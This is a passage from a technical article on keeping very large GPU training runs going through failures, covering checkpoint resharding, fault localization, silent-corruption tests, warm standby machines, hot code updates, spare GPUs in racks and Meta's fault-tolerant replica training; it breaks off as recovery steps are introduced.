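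Converting a checkpoint to another layout is called resharding. Wan, Han and colleagues counted how often this happened on ByteDance's platform over six months, and found 1,870 cases for resuming pretraining, 13,080 for moving models between training stages and 19,844 for evaluations. These figures cover image and video models as well as language models.

ByteDance's engineers used to write a separate conversion script for each kind of change. A conversion job downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded the result before training could continue. For resumed training, the job took 31 minutes on average. Leaving 9,600 GPUs idle for that long would waste about 5,000 GPU-hours.

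ByteCheckpoint avoids the conversion by recording where each saved piece belongs in the complete model. Every array of numbers has a name and a full shape. For each piece, a single index records the array's name, the piece's starting position, its size along each dimension and its location in the saved files. When training resumes, each GPU calculates which part of each array it needs under the new layout, looks up the saved pieces that overlap with that part and reads only those.

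Suppose four GPUs each saved 2,048 rows of an 8,192-row matrix, and the new layout divides the matrix among eight GPUs. The fourth GPU now needs rows 3,073 to 4,096. The index shows that these are the second half of the piece the second GPU saved, so the fourth GPU reads only that half.

To divide the optimizer's state evenly, training software often strings all the numbers into one list and cuts it into equal lengths, which can split a row between pieces. For example, cutting a matrix of three rows and two columns in half this way gives two pieces of one and a half rows each. ByteCheckpoint records such a piece as two smaller rectangles, while other software first reassembles the full arrays, which requires a lot of communication.

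The data loader needs similar treatment. Each replica has its own, which holds texts that it has read but not yet passed to the model. If the number of replicas changes, the software has to split or merge these sets of texts so that the run doesn't skip any or train on them twice. This can take longer than loading the model. When Wan, Han and colleagues moved a 70-billion-parameter model from 2,400 GPUs to 4,800, loading the model and optimizer took 62 seconds, but loading everything, including the data loader's state, took 401. Moving from 4,800 to 2,400 GPUs took 116 seconds in total.

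For the model and optimizer alone, ByteCheckpoint was 1.2 to 2 times as fast as Megatron's distributed checkpointing, which can also load a checkpoint under a new layout. Most of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding separate conversion jobs, which both systems do. In the tests, the loss continued smoothly after a change of layout and matched exactly after a restart with the same layout.

Systems from 2026 skip the files. *DynaTrain* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moves the state directly between GPUs over the network while the program keeps running. It gives every number a position in one complete virtual model, works out where the old and new layouts overlap, and sends each GPU the data it is missing. It also sets up the new communication groups while training continues under the old layout. Changing the layout took less than 2 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model and 4.36 seconds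 for a 235-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

*Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar transfer between GPUs and also finds it faster than using checkpoints. *LiveR* (2026) notes that many earlier systems can change the layout during training in only a few fixed ways, such as adding or removing replicas, because rearranging every kind of parallelism at once is much harder.

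Direct transfer works only if the state is in working GPUs, so the run still needs a backup in case a failed machine held the only live copy of some optimizer state. The time saved may also be small for a pretraining run with its own cluster. Thirty layout changes in 90 days would take about 16 hours at 31 minutes each, or 0.7% of the run. They would take about an hour, or 0.04%, at the 116 seconds ByteCheckpoint needed in the faster of its two tests, so a faster method could save very little. Direct transfer is more useful on shared clusters, where the number of available GPUs can change many times a day.

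## How is a faulty machine found without hours of idle time?

A run that restarts on a faulty machine will soon stop again, no matter how recent its checkpoint is, so the machine has to be found before the restart. On 9,600 GPUs, each minute of searching wastes 160 GPU-hours.

Wan and colleagues argue that locating a fault quickly but roughly is often better than taking longer to locate it exactly. Once engineers have narrowed the fault to a small group of machines, they can remove the whole group and restart, an approach Wan and colleagues call over-eviction. In ByteDance's 9,600-GPU runs, this usually means removing all eight machines in a pipeline group when only one or two are faulty.

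Suppose seven healthy machines with eight GPUs each spend three days in testing before they return to service. This uses up about 4,000 GPU-hours, as much as the whole run wastes by sitting idle for 25 minutes. Over-eviction therefore wastes less GPU time if an exact diagnosis would take more than 25 minutes longer. For a job on 128 GPUs, 4,000 GPU-hours equals 31 hours of idle time, and the eight evicted machines would be half of the job's hardware. The method makes sense only for large runs with enough spare machines ready to take over.

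### From quick checks to replay

ByteDance had already automated much of the search in MegaScale, the older system that Jiang and colleagues described in 2024. Each machine regularly sent a status message with its logs and a measure of its network traffic. Traffic follows a similar pattern in every training step, so a change can signal a fault even without an error message. If traffic stopped, MegaScale paused the run and tested the machines. If it only fell or fluctuated, engineers got an alert and had to investigate by hand. Over several weeks on more than 10,000 GPUs, MegaScale handled more than 90% of faults automatically, and detection and testing took less than ten minutes on average.

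The newer system, ByteRobust, automates more of this work. It tries quick remedies first, and slower ones only if the run still fails. For most of these remedies, Wan and colleagues report how often each one resolved a failure in 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs.

| Step | Action | Share of failures resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Checks during training | Remove a machine that a check clearly identifies | 32.52% |
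| Tests after a stop | Test GPUs and network links, and remove machines that fail | Not reported |
| Retry | Restart on the same machines | 22.70% |
| Code rollback | Return to an earlier version of the program | 9.20% |
| Replay | Repeat the training on small groups of machines | 1.23% |

The reported shares add up to about 66%. The rest presumably includes failures that ByteRobust resolved through tests after the job stopped or through its separate method for hangs and slowdowns.

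The checks that run during training query the network, the GPUs and the operating system every few seconds without using the GPUs' computing power. They detect an operating-system fault in about 2 seconds, a lost GPU in 10 and a broken network card in 30. Without these checks, most such faults would first show up as a timeout after ten minutes or more. If a GPU disappears, ByteRobust stops the run and removes the machine without further tests. For network trouble, it waits for repeated alerts, such as two within five minutes, because a dropped link often recovers on its own.

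Some crashes don't point to any machine. If the log shows an ordinary programming error, ByteRobust immediately rolls back the code. Otherwise, it tests the machines. After an error in the collective library, for example, it runs Nvidia's diagnostic tool, EUD, on the GPUs, then measures the bandwidth between the GPUs inside each machine, and finally has neighboring machines exchange data. If all the machines pass, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the run. If the run fails again, it treats the latest code as the likely cause.

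A successful retry doesn't prove that the fault was temporary. Some of the 22.70% may have come from GPUs that fail only occasionally, and those GPUs may have caused new failures later.

### Finding the right error message

Even when the logs contain a clue, it can be hard to find. *L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025, a different team from MegaScale's) studied 428 failure reports from a large cloud provider, for jobs that used 941 processors on average. Diagnosis took an average of 34.7 hours and required the training logs in 89.9% of cases. These logs averaged 17 gigabytes per failure. In a sample of 100 failures, only 55% of the useful log lines were labeled "error", and many lines with that label had nothing to do with the failure.

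Their software, L4, narrows the search with three comparisons. It discards messages that also appear in successful jobs with the same settings. It then counts each kind of message on each machine and looks for unusual counts, since all the machines should be doing nearly the same work. Finally, it compares the messages from each training step with those from the previous ten.

Engineers had traced 42 of the 100 sampled failures to a hardware fault in a particular machine. L4 ranked the faulty machine first in 65.8% of these cases and among the top eight in 91.2%. Choosing the machine with the earliest error was right only 47.3% of the time, and choosing the one with the most errors was right 36.7% of the time.

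A job on 1,024 machines failed after 20 hours and left 71 gigabytes of logs. L4 picked out eight machines. Engineers found a defective processor in one of them, and the other seven had logged errors because they were communicating with it. Removing all eight would have let the job restart before anyone inspected them. But in 10.1% of the 428 failures, the logs contained no useful clue.

### Hangs

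A hang usually produces no error message, so ByteRobust treats ten minutes without network traffic as a warning sign. It then collects a stack trace (a list of the functions a process is in the middle of running) from every training process. It also collects traces from the separate processes that load data and save checkpoints, because the fault may be there. ByteRobust groups identical traces together and treats the machines that produced the most common ones as healthy.

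Wan and colleagues illustrate this with the 16-machine hang described earlier.

| Machines | Where their processes were waiting | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | Gradient exchange between replicas | Healthy |
| 12 and 13 | Receiving gradients within the pipeline | Outlier |
| 14 | Sending gradients within the pipeline | Outlier |
| 15 | A collective in the backward pass | Outlier |

The four outliers have three different traces, but all belong to the same pipeline group. ByteRobust removes the whole group, machines 12 to 15, without determining where the hang began. If only machine 15 is faulty, the run also loses three healthy machines.

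Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool at Meta that looks for the exact machine instead. Every 5 to 20 seconds, it collects records of each GPU's communication. When a run hangs, the tool builds a graph of which collectives are waiting for which others. The run is blocked at a collective at the end of the chain, which isn't waiting for any other. The tool then builds a second graph for the GPUs in that collective, using the records to tell whether each GPU failed to join or joined but made no progress. The GPUs at the end of the chain in this second graph are the suspects.

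In ByteDance's example, such a graph would ideally lead from the gradient exchange on machines 0–11 to the stalled pipeline and then to the collective on machine 15, so the run would lose one machine instead of four.

Meta's analysis takes less than five seconds, even for a job on 32,000 GPUs. To test it, Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 faults that made jobs hang. The tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases. In the others, it produced a short list that included the faulty server, usually because it couldn't distinguish a fault in the sender from one in the receiver. The test jobs used only hundreds of GPUs each, and real faults may be less clear-cut than injected ones.

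*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), also from Meta, says the company needed its own tool because the monitor built into Nvidia's collective library has trouble tracing a failure that spreads from one kind of parallel group to another. The monitor also doesn't track well enough whether a GPU has started a collective, which is often the best clue to where a hang began.

*CCL-D* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from Ant Group, counts the individual sends and receives inside each collective. If a GPU never entered the collective, the software flags that GPU as the cause. If some GPUs hang and others don't, it flags the ones that don't, because they are probably running a different operation. If all of them entered and all of them hang, it treats the cause as a hardware fault and flags the GPU with the fewest sends and receives.

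In the month before Ant Group introduced CCL-D, engineers diagnosed four hangs by hand, taking an average of 47 hours. In a month with CCL-D, 18 hangs took about six minutes each to diagnose, including the five minutes the software waits before raising an alarm. The two months had different faults, but that can hardly explain a drop from 47 hours to six minutes. However, only three of the 36 hangs and slowdowns across both months involved more than 2,048 GPUs.

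If exact diagnosis takes only a few minutes, there is little reason to remove healthy machines. Wan and colleagues expect over-eviction to become less necessary as diagnostic tools improve, and consider it most useful on new hardware, when the tools are still immature.

### Slow machines

ByteRobust also uses stack traces to find slow machines. It collects them every ten seconds for five rounds, and each time it flags the parallel group with the most outliers. It then removes the group with the most flags.

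In a test on 16 GPUs, Gu and colleagues found that stack traces could locate all kinds of hangs but no slowdowns, because a slow machine runs the same functions as the others. Their version of stack analysis lacked ByteRobust's repeated rounds, which should help when a machine is very slow. But a machine that takes 10% longer than its peers is visibly behind only about a tenth of the time, so five snapshots at random moments would all miss it in about 60% of cases.

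Timing the collectives is more direct. Meta's tool adds up the time each GPU spends in them and flags the GPU with the lowest total as suspect, because it probably joins last, when the others are already waiting. For example, if a collective normally takes 10 milliseconds and one GPU arrives 30 milliseconds late, that GPU spends 10 milliseconds in the collective and the others spend 40.

If the network is slow instead, every GPU may spend 40 milliseconds there, and the lowest total reveals nothing. CCL-D separates the two cases with a simple ratio:

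P = (T_max − T_min) / (T_max − T_base)

T_max and T_min are the longest and shortest times that any GPU spends in the collective, and T_base is the normal time. With the late GPU, P = (40 − 10)/(40 − 10) = 1. With the slow network, P = (40 − 40)/(40 − 10) = 0. If P is above 0.6, CCL-D flags the GPU with the shortest time. If P is below 0.4, it flags the GPU that sends or receives data most slowly. In between, it checks for both problems.

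Some teams don't measure individual steps. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a pretraining project on 504 GPUs whose operators repeatedly removed slow machines, which they noticed only when one training session ran more slowly than another.

Amazon's Guard system, described in *GUARD*, monitors machines during training and tests suspicious ones separately. The main signal is the time per training step. Guard also compares each machine's temperature, clock speed, power use and network performance with those of its peers in the same job, and flags a machine only if several measurements stay unusual for some time. Its response depends on how much the run has slowed:

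- If there is no visible slowdown, the machine keeps working under closer observation.
- If the run is about 10% slower, Guard waits until the next checkpoint before it acts.
- If the run is at least 20% slower or has stalled, Guard restarts it immediately with a replacement.

The suspected machine then goes through a separate test of one to two hours, called a sweep. The sweep measures how fast each GPU computes under sustained load and how fast the GPUs exchange data. It also pairs the machine with another to test the network between them. Testing groups of four or eight machines revealed little more than testing pairs.

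These tests can catch faults that ordinary checks miss. When a GPU's network card fails, for example, the collective library may send that GPU's data through another GPU's card without reporting the failure. Communication still works, so a simple test passes, but the two GPUs now share one card. In one such case at Amazon, fixing the card cut the step time from 8.7 to 8.4 seconds.

Guard wrongly flagged 12.4% of healthy samples and missed 7.8% of faulty ones. Jiang and colleagues found that only about 0.5% of the machines in their cluster were substantially slow. If Guard's error rates applied to 1,000 machines with five slow ones, it would flag four or five of the slow machines and about 123 healthy ones. The sweep is therefore essential, because most of the machines that reach it may be healthy.

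*GUARD* reports these results from several months of pretraining on thousands of GPUs:

| Checks in use | Mean time to failure | Human intervention time | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hardware and network tests | 6.6 hours | 5.6 hours | 5% |
| Standard tests and sweeps | 8.1 hours | 2.0 hours | 10% |
| The same, with monitoring during training | 9.2 hours | 1.2 hours | 14% |
| The same, with improved sweeps | 16.7 hours | 0.5 hours | 17% |

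The average step time fell from 17 seconds to 10, and the variation in step time between runs fell from 20% to 1%. But an MFU of 5% is far below MegaScale's 55.2%, so the cluster had a lot of room to improve. Operators of a better-tuned run could not expect its MFU to triple.

### Silent corruption

At ByteDance, Nvidia's EUD tool catches only 70% of the faults it should. ByteDance and Meta therefore also look for silent corruption with deterministic tests, which should give exactly the same result every time.

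In ordinary training, rounding alone can make healthy machines produce slightly different results. A deterministic test fixes the data, the starting parameters and the order of the arithmetic, so even a tiny difference in results points to a fault.

ByteDance's test, MiniGPT, runs one training step on each machine, using a small model with the same kind of structure as the one in the real run. Meta's test trains for a fixed number of steps on a single server, then compares the resulting checkpoint with those from other runs. To make the arithmetic repeatable, Meta's engineers turn off some fast attention routines and the software that automatically chooses between GPU routines. A GPU that makes mistakes only in a routine the test doesn't use could pass. A GPU with a rare fault could also pass, since a short test gives the fault few chances to appear.

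If the machines pass these tests and neither a retry nor a code rollback helps, ByteRobust replays the training on small groups of machines. It keeps the sizes of the tensor and pipeline groups but uses fewer replicas and fewer layers. The machines then compute and communicate much as they did in the real run, unlike in a standard stress test.

The replay has two phases. Wan and colleagues give an example with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, in groups of four. In the horizontal phase, each group contains consecutive machines, so the first group is 0 to 3, the next is 4 to 7, and so on. All six groups train at the same time, and only group 3 (machines 12 to 15) goes wrong, so the faulty machine is one of those four.

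In the vertical phase, ByteRobust regroups the machines by their remainder when divided by 6. This time only group 1 goes wrong, which contains machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Machine 13 is the only one in both faulty groups:

⌊13/4⌋ = 3 and 13 mod 6 = 1

The two-phase method always needs two rounds, while a search that halves the suspects each time would need up to five for 24 machines and 11 for 1,200.

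The answer is unique as long as the groups are no larger than the number of groups, because the consecutive machines in a group then all have different remainders. With four groups of six, the horizontal phase might narrow the search to machines 12 to 17, but the vertical phase could not separate 13 from 17 because both have a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. A large run easily meets the condition. For example, 1,200 machines in groups of eight make 150 groups.

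The method also assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is typical of silent corruption. If machines 14 and 21 were both faulty, horizontal groups 3 and 5 and vertical groups 2 and 3 would go wrong. Machines 14, 15, 20 and 21 would all be suspects, because each belongs to one of those horizontal groups and one of those vertical groups. Engineers would have to remove all four, including two healthy machines, or test them further.

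A fault that doesn't recur is probably a bigger problem. If a defective GPU has a 50% chance of going wrong in each replay, it will go wrong in both phases only 25% of the time.

SCOUT, Wang's system, checks GPUs without stopping the run. Between some training steps, it gives the same input to GPUs that hold the same part of the model in different replicas and has them repeat a small piece of the computation. It compares short numerical signatures of their results. If more than half of the signatures match, SCOUT flags the GPUs with different signatures as possibly faulty. Testing one layer of a 50-layer model with three inputs every 20 steps would add about 3/(20 × 50) = 0.3% to the training time.

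This method can find several faulty GPUs at once. In Llama 3's layout, SCOUT could compare 128 GPUs at a time and find the faulty ones even if as many as 63 were wrong. With only two replicas, it could detect a disagreement but not identify which GPU was right. A defect that affected most of the GPUs in the same way would make the healthy ones look faulty. In Wang's tests, SCOUT located all 344 injected numerical faults and raised no alarm in 30 fault-free runs. But the main test system had only 16 GPUs, and software-injected faults may be easier to catch than a GPU that goes wrong once a week.

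Altenbernd and colleagues leave the machine in place. When their software detects a potentially harmful update, it repeats the latest training step to try to undo the damage. This worked in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, but repeating a step doesn't identify the faulty GPU, which can corrupt another step later.

### How much time the quick checks save

Wan and colleagues compared ByteRobust with selective stress testing, using incidents from two large pretraining runs at ByteDance. Selective stress testing is a common practice in which engineers use logs and exit codes to decide which hardware tests to run.

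| Symptom | ByteRobust, mean | ByteRobust, longest | Selective stress testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU unavailable | 10 s | 10 s | 120 s |
| GPU memory error | 10 s | 10 s | 600 s |
| Remote file system error | 58 s | 65 s | Cause not found |
| Network error | 60 s | 60 s | 288 s |
| CUDA error | 93 s | 600 s | 518 s, or cause not found |
| Operating-system crash | 109 s | 120 s | 168 s |
| NaN value | 4,289 s | 7,200 s | 7,200 s, or cause not found |

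Hardware tests can't find a mistake in the program, which explains some of the missing results. The times are not fully comparable, because the stress-testing times cover only the tests, while ByteRobust's times run until training has restarted. Wan and colleagues describe ByteRobust's times as starting with "failure localization", so it is unclear how much of the search they include. The NaN figure must include most of the search, because a restart alone takes about a minute.

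For most symptoms, ByteRobust saves between one and ten minutes per incident. It saves seven minutes on a CUDA error, the most common incident on ByteDance's platform, which amounts to about 1,100 GPU-hours on 9,600 GPUs.

NaN values still took an average of 71 minutes to resolve, which would waste about 11,400 GPU-hours on a run of that size. One such incident takes as much time as 46 CUDA errors. Over-eviction might shorten the search even here. Once the horizontal phase of a replay has found a faulty group of eight machines, engineers could remove the whole group. By the estimate at the start of this section, that would waste fewer GPU-hours than continuing the search if the vertical phase took more than about 25 minutes.

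## How is a run restarted quickly, on new machines or with new code?

After the recovery system removes a faulty machine, the run needs a replacement, and all the other GPUs have to restart too. At Meta, a full restart on 98,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes, which wasted up to about 16,000 GPU-hours.

### Where the time goes

Salpekar and colleagues timed the stages of a restart at several sizes.

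| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding machines | The job gives back all its GPUs and asks Meta's cloud for a new set | Up to 5 minutes |
| Connecting the GPUs | The collective library sets up every connection again | 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs, about 200 on 98,000 |
| Loading | The program starts, checks the machines and loads the checkpoint | About the same at every size |
| First training step | The program compiles GPU routines and prepares the data loader | Up to several minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a normal step |

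Connecting six times as many GPUs took almost 12 times as long, even though Meta had modified its collective communication library to start faster. The time for the first step varied most when the whole job had been resubmitted, probably because the program then had more to rebuild. Salpekar and colleagues could not afford to repeat tests of this size, so the times for individual stages are uncertain.

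*TrainMover* (Lao, Gao et al., 2026) gives a similar breakdown for 8,192-GPU jobs at a large cloud provider, where a restart took 6.47 minutes on average. Stopping the job took half a minute and replacing machines took 1.5 minutes. Starting the program took the remaining 4.45 minutes, with 1.56 spent loading the checkpoint from remote storage, 1.09 connecting the GPUs and 1.80 on first-time preparations such as compiling. Even if the checkpoint had loaded instantly from memory, the restart would have taken almost five minutes. Connecting the GPUs took nearly four times as long as at Meta even though there were half as many, so the time depends heavily on the software.

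A run with twice as many GPUs fails about twice as often. Each restart would have to take half as long for the run to lose the same share of its time to restarts, but larger runs take longer to restart.

### Warm standbys

Resubmitting a job releases thousands of healthy machines to replace one faulty machine. Keeping a few machines in reserve avoids this, and Salpekar and colleagues found that it greatly shortened the search for replacements.

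ByteDance prepares these machines, called warm standbys, in advance. As Wan and colleagues describe it, each standby runs self-tests, installs the software environment and starts the training program. The program stops at a set point and polls the controller to check whether the run needs it, while the machine stays in a low-power mode. After an eviction, the controller wakes as many standbys as the run needs, and their programs continue from where they stopped. The controller then prepares new standbys in the background.

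The other machines still have to wait while a new one connects and runs its slow first training step. Lao and colleagues moved most of this work to before the failure. Their standby machine runs training steps alone, with recorded data in place of messages from other machines, so its GPU routines are compiled and its memory is allocated before the standby is needed. One standby can replace any machine in the run because they all do much the same work. The working machines keep their existing connections and replace only those to the failed machine. In tests on 1,024 GPUs, training stopped for about 20 seconds. This figure assumes that the system finds the faulty machine instantly, and connecting the GPUs may take longer in a much larger run.

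### How many standbys to keep

ByteDance estimates the chance p that a machine fails on a given day and treats failures as independent. The chance that exactly k of N machines fail that day follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = [N! / (k! × (N − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

The company keeps the smallest number of standby machines that is sufficient on at least 99% of days. Wan and colleagues report four such numbers, but not the failure rate used to calculate them. A daily failure rate of 0.12% per machine, inferred here from those numbers, reproduces all four.

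| Machines | Average failures per day | Standbys | Days on which they suffice | Days on which one fewer would suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.15 | 2 | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 256 | 0.31 | 2 | 99.6% | 96.2% |
| 512 | 0.61 | 3 | 99.6% | 97.6% |
| 1,024 | 1.23 | 4 | 99.2% | 96.4% |

Only rates between about 0.117% and 0.125% fit all four rows. Such a rate is plausible given ByteDance's dense run on 1,200 machines, where the recovery system removed machines in 143 incidents over 90 days, or 0.13% per machine per day. In the mixture-of-experts run, it did so in 80 incidents over 30 days, or 0.22%. By the same rule, 1,200 machines would need five standbys at 0.13% and seven at 0.22%.

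The rule is cautious because it treats all failures on the same day as simultaneous, although the controller can often prepare a new standby between two failures. An idle standby uses 24 machine-hours a day. Suppose that being one standby short delays a 1,024-machine run by ten minutes, which wastes 171 machine-hours. A standby then saves more machine time than it uses if the run needs it on more than 14% of days. The run would need the second standby on 35% of days, the third on 13% and the fourth on 4%, so by this measure the third nearly breaks even and the fourth uses more time than it saves. The fourth would still be worth having if healthy machines were scarce and the delay could last hours. All four standbys add only 0.4% to the size of the run.

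A switch failure can take 32 machines offline at once. Keeping 32 standbys ready would use 768 machine-hours a day, which would be worthwhile only if such failures happened more than four times a day. ByteDance instead uses the standbys it has and schedules the remaining replacements in the ordinary way. Even in tests that included such failures, Wan and colleagues found that warm standbys made restarts up to 10.87 times as fast.

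Over-eviction could use up the standbys more often than the binomial formula predicts, because the formula counts only machines that fail, while the recovery system may remove a whole pipeline group of eight. With five standbys, the system would then have to find three more machines before training could resume. This delay offsets some of the time saved by not searching for the faulty machine.

### New code on the same machines

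A deliberate change to the program needs no new machines. ByteDance therefore uses hot updates, which stop the training program and restart it with new code on the same machines, without rebuilding their software environment. Wan and colleagues compared hot updates with requeueing the whole job by measuring the time from the request until the job resumed, using five code changes at each size.

| GPUs | Full requeue | Hot update |
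|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 454 s | 46 s |
| 4,096 | 545 s | 51 s |
| 8,192 | 635 s | 54 s |
| 16,384 | 768 s | 65 s |

At the largest size, each hot update saves about 3,200 GPU-hours. Wan and colleagues call these figures scheduling times, so the figures may leave out part of the program's start-up. In the breakdown by Lao and colleagues, program start-up alone took more than four minutes on half as many GPUs.

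The system stops training immediately to apply urgent changes, such as bug fixes. Less urgent changes, such as a new optimization or software version, wait for the next failure, when the run has to restart anyway. If no failure occurs within a set time, 24 hours by default, the system applies them then.

The 24-hour limit hardly matters in a very large run. At Llama 3's rate of one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours, only 0.04% of updates would wait the full 24 hours. ByteDance's dense run had a failure about every 14 hours, so about 18% would wait that long. On 1,000 GPUs with ByteDance's failure rate per GPU, 84% would, and waiting would seldom avoid an extra stop for the update.

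Waiting also loses time if the update makes training faster. A 5% speedup would gain about nine minutes of training over 3.1 hours, much more than the 65 seconds lost to a stop. At Llama 3's failure rate, waiting saves time only if the speedup is below about 0.6%. With a 768-second requeue, the break-even point would be about 7%. Fast hot updates therefore leave little reason to delay a worthwhile optimization, although the break-even point is somewhat higher if the first step after each restart is slow. Waiting makes more sense for changes that don't affect speed.

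Keeping the same machines also makes a later crash easier to explain. A requeued job may receive machines with undetected faults, so if it crashes, engineers have to suspect both the new machines and the new code. After a hot update, the job runs on machines that were running the old program minutes earlier, so engineers can suspect the new code first. In a very large run, though, an unrelated failure can still easily follow within the hour.

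Delayed updates lose part of this advantage. If the system applies new code while replacing a failed machine, the code and the hardware change in the same restart, so either could be the source of a later problem. The standby machine has passed its tests, but such tests miss some faults, and the recovery system may have removed the wrong machine and left the faulty one in the run. A team that cares most about clear diagnosis would apply the update separately, which stops the run for about another minute.

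### Code rollback as a repair and a test

ByteDance also uses hot updates to roll back code when the machines pass their tests but the run keeps failing. If the older version runs, the system treats the newer code as the cause, and the engineers responsible for that code can look for the mistake while training continues. A rollback takes far less time than replaying the training on small groups of machines.

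In ByteDance's two large runs, 25 of the 26 rollbacks followed implicit failures. A quick experiment is most useful for these failures because engineers have little other evidence.

Restarting with older code to find the cause of a failure can mislead engineers if a machine fails only occasionally. Suppose they consider new code and an intermittent hardware fault equally likely, and the hardware fault would stop the run every two hours on average. The older version will run normally if the new code is to blame, but it also has a 61% chance of getting through its first hour if a machine is to blame. An hour of successful training therefore raises the probability that the new code was at fault only from 50% to 62%. After six hours, it reaches 95%.

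Some defective GPUs malfunction only in certain operations. If an update introduces such an operation, the run will fail with the new code and work with the old, even though the new code is correct. Engineers could check for this by trying the update on other machines, but if the run uses the whole cluster, they can replace only a few.

Machines that fail during an update may already have been faulty before it. Vashishtha (2026), in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release*, describes a firmware update that stopped automatically because too many machines had failed to reboot properly. Those machines had already been stuck for hours because of a known hardware problem, which the reboot exposed. The team changed its check to exclude machines that were unhealthy before the update and then finished the rollout. Restarting a run with new training code could expose existing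 faults in the same way, so engineers need a record of each machine's condition from before the change.

Some changes are also hard to reverse. Vashishtha's team works on firmware, drivers and other software beneath the training program, where an old version of one component may not work with a new version of another. Before each release, the team moves test machines to the new version and back 20 times over four days. In the training program itself, if engineers change the parallel layout or add a model component, the older code may be unable to read checkpoints saved since the change. They would then have to convert those checkpoints or restart from one saved before the change.

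### Spare GPUs inside each rack

Meta's Prometheus cluster keeps far more hardware in reserve than ByteDance. According to ServerNews, 64 of the 72 GPUs in each closely connected group work at a time, and the other eight are spares. A failure still interrupts training, but the run recovers faster because a replacement is already in the rack. Quirk and colleagues at Meta recommend the same split in their analysis of spare capacity.

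This leaves 11% of the GPUs out of the run, compared with 0.4% for ByteDance's four standbys per 1,024 machines. A shared pool also takes up a smaller share of the machines as a run grows. At a daily failure rate of 0.12%, ByteDance's rule would call for 25 standbys for 12,500 machines, or 0.2%. Spares inside racks take up the same share at any size, because spares in one rack can't replace failed GPUs in another.

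ByteDance can pool its standbys because any of its machines can replace any other. In the newer racks, a replacement GPU has to be in the same rack as the one that failed, because each tensor-parallel group has to stay within one rack. In Reflection AI's racks, which also hold 72 GPUs, the internal links carry about 18 times as much data per GPU as the network between racks. A spare GPU in another rack would force the group's traffic onto that slower network and slow the whole run.

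Without a spare in the same rack, losing one tray of two GPUs can put all 72 out of use. If trays fail at the rate Quirk and colleagues assume and each repair takes 24 hours, a tray is out of service 0.12% of the time, and a rack of 36 trays has at least one out of service 4.2% of the time. Eight spare GPUs would cover almost all of these cases, leaving mainly faults that disable the whole rack.

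So Meta's real alternative to keeping spares inside racks is to keep whole racks in reserve. Quirk and colleagues compared the two options for a cluster of 1,024 racks.

| | 72 working GPUs per rack | 64 working and 8 spare |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs held as spares inside racks | 0% | 11.1% |
| GPUs held in spare racks | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| GPU time spent on productive training | 68.8% | 68.5% |
| Speed gain from redistributed power | None | 3.4% |
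| Speed gain from the large group of linked GPUs | 18% | 17% |
| Combined output, expressed in GPUs | 59,821 | 61,134 |

The layout with spares inside racks holds back 12.5% of the GPUs in total, compared with 8.6% for the other layout, but spends almost the same share of GPU time on training because its other losses are smaller. It is about 2% ahead overall because the working GPUs can use power that the idle ones don't need. Without that extra power, it would be about 1% behind.

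These results come from a mathematical model. A simulation with the same assumptions gave the same share of productive time to within 1%, which checks the calculation but not the assumed failure rates. Spare racks can become the better choice if trays are more reliable or repairs are faster. Quirk and colleagues also found that rules about which racks can work together may leave some usable racks idle. Smaller groups of linked GPUs need fewer spares, but these rules can cancel that advantage.

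At the assumed rates, one spare tray, or two GPUs, would be enough about 99.9% of the time, so reliability alone would hardly require eight spares per rack. Eight are probably set aside because that leaves 64 GPUs, and a power of two makes it easier to divide a model evenly. Reflection AI also uses 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack. It allocates machines only in powers of two and values having the same number in every rack.

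The spare GPUs can do other work. Reflection AI's scheduler gives each run the 16 best-performing machines in a rack of 18, with four GPUs per machine. The other two machines do lower-priority work until the main job needs them. This keeps the spares in use as long as the company has enough small jobs it can interrupt.

A job can also need fewer spare racks if it keeps using racks that have a failed GPU. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) simulated a job in which each replica spans eight racks. To keep its full batch size without pausing, the job needs 90 spare racks if a failed GPU puts its whole replica out of use, but only 16 if the affected tensor-parallel group continues with fewer GPUs.

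## Can training continue while a failed part is repaired?

Almost all the GPUs that stop for a synchronous restart are healthy. Salpekar and colleagues argue that a run on 100,000 GPUs would lose too much time this way. They estimate that with a failure every 18 minutes and restarts of up to 10 minutes, only 44% of the time would be left for training.

Even this figure depends on having a very recent checkpoint. Meta's system writes one to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *PHOENIX* that returning to such a checkpoint would lose an average of 16.7 minutes of work. With only 8 minutes of training between failures, a run that relied on these checkpoints would hardly progress.

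Meta's alternative is FT-HSDP (fault-tolerant hybrid-sharded data parallelism). When a GPU fails, only the replica that contains it stops for repair, and the others continue training.

### How FT-HSDP removes and readmits a replica

FT-HSDP divides a run into 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs in a single datacenter building. Only the gradient exchange crosses between buildings, and messages between buildings take about 30 times as long as messages within a rack. This exchange is also the only collective operation that the replicas share, so after a failure the healthy replicas have to change the membership of only one kind of communication group.

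Ordinary collective libraries don't let training continue during a repair. With an earlier Meta prototype, every machine therefore had to restart to rebuild its connections, which took several minutes and cancelled most of the benefit. Salpekar and colleagues attribute this to the design of Nvidia's library, in which the GPU drives the communication. GPUs can move and add large amounts of data quickly, but they are poorly suited to deciding which errors to retry or which connections to replace.

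In Meta's fault-tolerant all-reduce, the CPU chooses the members, manages the connections and handles errors, while the GPU moves and adds the gradients. If a peer stops responding, the CPU reports an error that the training program can recover from, and the healthy GPUs keep their state in memory. If a GPU's own network card is broken, the software ends that GPU's process. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* lists this all-reduce among the features of Meta's communication library. In tests with 2 to 16 GPUs, the all-reduce ran at 93% to 103% of the speed of Nvidia's version.

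Recovery from a failure has five steps:

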